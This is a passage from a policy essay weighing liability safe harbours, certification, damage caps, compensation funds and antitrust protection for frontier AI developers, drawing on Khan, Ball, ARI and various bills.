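The standards needed to certify developers are not yet good enough. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed a federal plan that OpenAI had published on June 2 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan noted that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model and that few auditors are qualified to assess frontier developers. The paper also warned Congress not to displace state laws before their federal replacements were ready. A safe harbour could create a similar gap if its protection began before the standards existed.

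Better audits may also not be available soon. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Only the highest level, which they don't think is feasible yet, would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. A developer that hid its failed tests might therefore get the same certificate as an honest one.

Certifiers that compete for customers also have a reason to be lenient. Ball argues that careful developers would avoid a lax certifier, because all its clients would lose their protection if the commission revoked its licence. But the threat may not be believable. If one certifier covered three of the five largest developers, the commission would have to expose all three to lawsuits because of one client's disaster. Khan suggests that the government could assess frontier developers itself, since there are so few.

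Even an honest certifier could miss a danger, and the victims would then bear the losses. The 300 poisoned people didn't choose the certifier or agree to its standards. The developer would also have less reason to take precautions the certifier didn't require, such as hiring staff to review flagged conversations.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government should set mandatory safety standards, with input from others. It also argues that compliance shouldn't create immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. Anthropic's 2026 framework takes the same position in almost the same words.

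ARI's position is hard to rebut when legislators are willing to pass a mandate, because they can require an audit without offering protection in return, as Illinois did. A safe harbour makes more sense if a mandate can't pass, or if legislators want developers to meet a standard well above the minimum.

OpenAI's plan is less definite. It says that liability law shouldn't provide "blanket safe harbors", which Khan calls "a stance rather than a standard". The plan doesn't specify whether compliance would protect a developer from a claim or only be evidence that the developer had been careful, a difference that could decide the town's case.

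### Can better terms fix the problems?

Supporters of safe harbours can answer some of these objections by excluding the worst conduct from protection. Ball's exclusion for gross negligence is broader than the RISE Act's for recklessness, and both are much broader than the exclusion for intentional harm in the first version of SB 813. But none would help the townspeople if the developer had forgotten to rerun its tests. A rebuttable presumption would help them more, because they could still win by proving ordinary carelessness.

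Ball also suggests limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer would get only a presumption or no protection. This is roughly the reverse of SB 3444, which protected developers only from liability for very large disasters. Ball's version would give the town a better chance of compensation after a catastrophe, but it would remove liability for smaller harms, which developers can usually afford to pay for. He admits that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit could start.

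A cap on damages would guarantee victims some money if they won. American nuclear operators have such a cap, along with compulsory insurance and a shared pool for serious accidents. But a cap weakens the incentive to take care. In the earlier example, a $2 billion cap would cut the developer's expected loss from $40 million to $20 million a year, less than the cost of the filter. The cap would therefore have to apply only to developers that had installed the filter.

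A compensation fund could pay victims without making them prove negligence. Ball cites estimates that about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine-injury programme. This is a good argument for a fund, but Ball's plan doesn't include one, so people harmed by a certified developer might get nothing.

An AI fund would also take a long time to build. If five developers each paid in $100 million a year, it would need 20 years to collect $10 billion. The government would probably have to guarantee any shortfall in the meantime. Developers would need to pay more when their models were riskier, or the fund would give them little reason to be careful.

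An expiry date would at least limit the damage from a bad standard. If a safe harbour lasted three years, legislators would have to look at the evidence before renewing it. Developers replace their models much more often than that, which weakens any objection from them that three years is too short to plan around.

These changes work best together. A temporary presumption in favour of developers that pass continuing outside checks would put the town at a fairly small disadvantage, since it could still present its evidence. Permanent immunity would disadvantage it much more, and no auditor can yet offer the level of proof that might justify it.

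### Legal cover for cooperation

Developers may also want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Ball notes that they could save effort by sharing safety research, but doing so directly might break the law. He suggests that a government or private governance body could act as an intermediary.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If two developers exchange prompts that get past their biology filters, both can fix the problem and still compete. If they agree to delay their next models until both have better filters, the public may be safer, but they are also withholding products from customers. Courts are suspicious of such agreements because companies can use safety as an excuse to avoid competing.

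Congress addressed a similar problem in 1984 with a law that lets companies notify the government of joint research projects. If the companies are then sued under antitrust law, the court weighs the project's benefits against its harms, and if they lose, they owe actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A law for AI safety could do the same for shared tests and safeguards, while excluding agreements on prices or wages. Agreements to delay a model would need closer supervision, perhaps with a regulator approving each one.

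This kind of antitrust protection would leave both the poisoning claim and the overdose claim intact. It would also help a careful developer that fears losing customers to a less careful one. A company that wants only to cooperate on safety should therefore be willing to accept antitrust protection without protection from injured people's claims.
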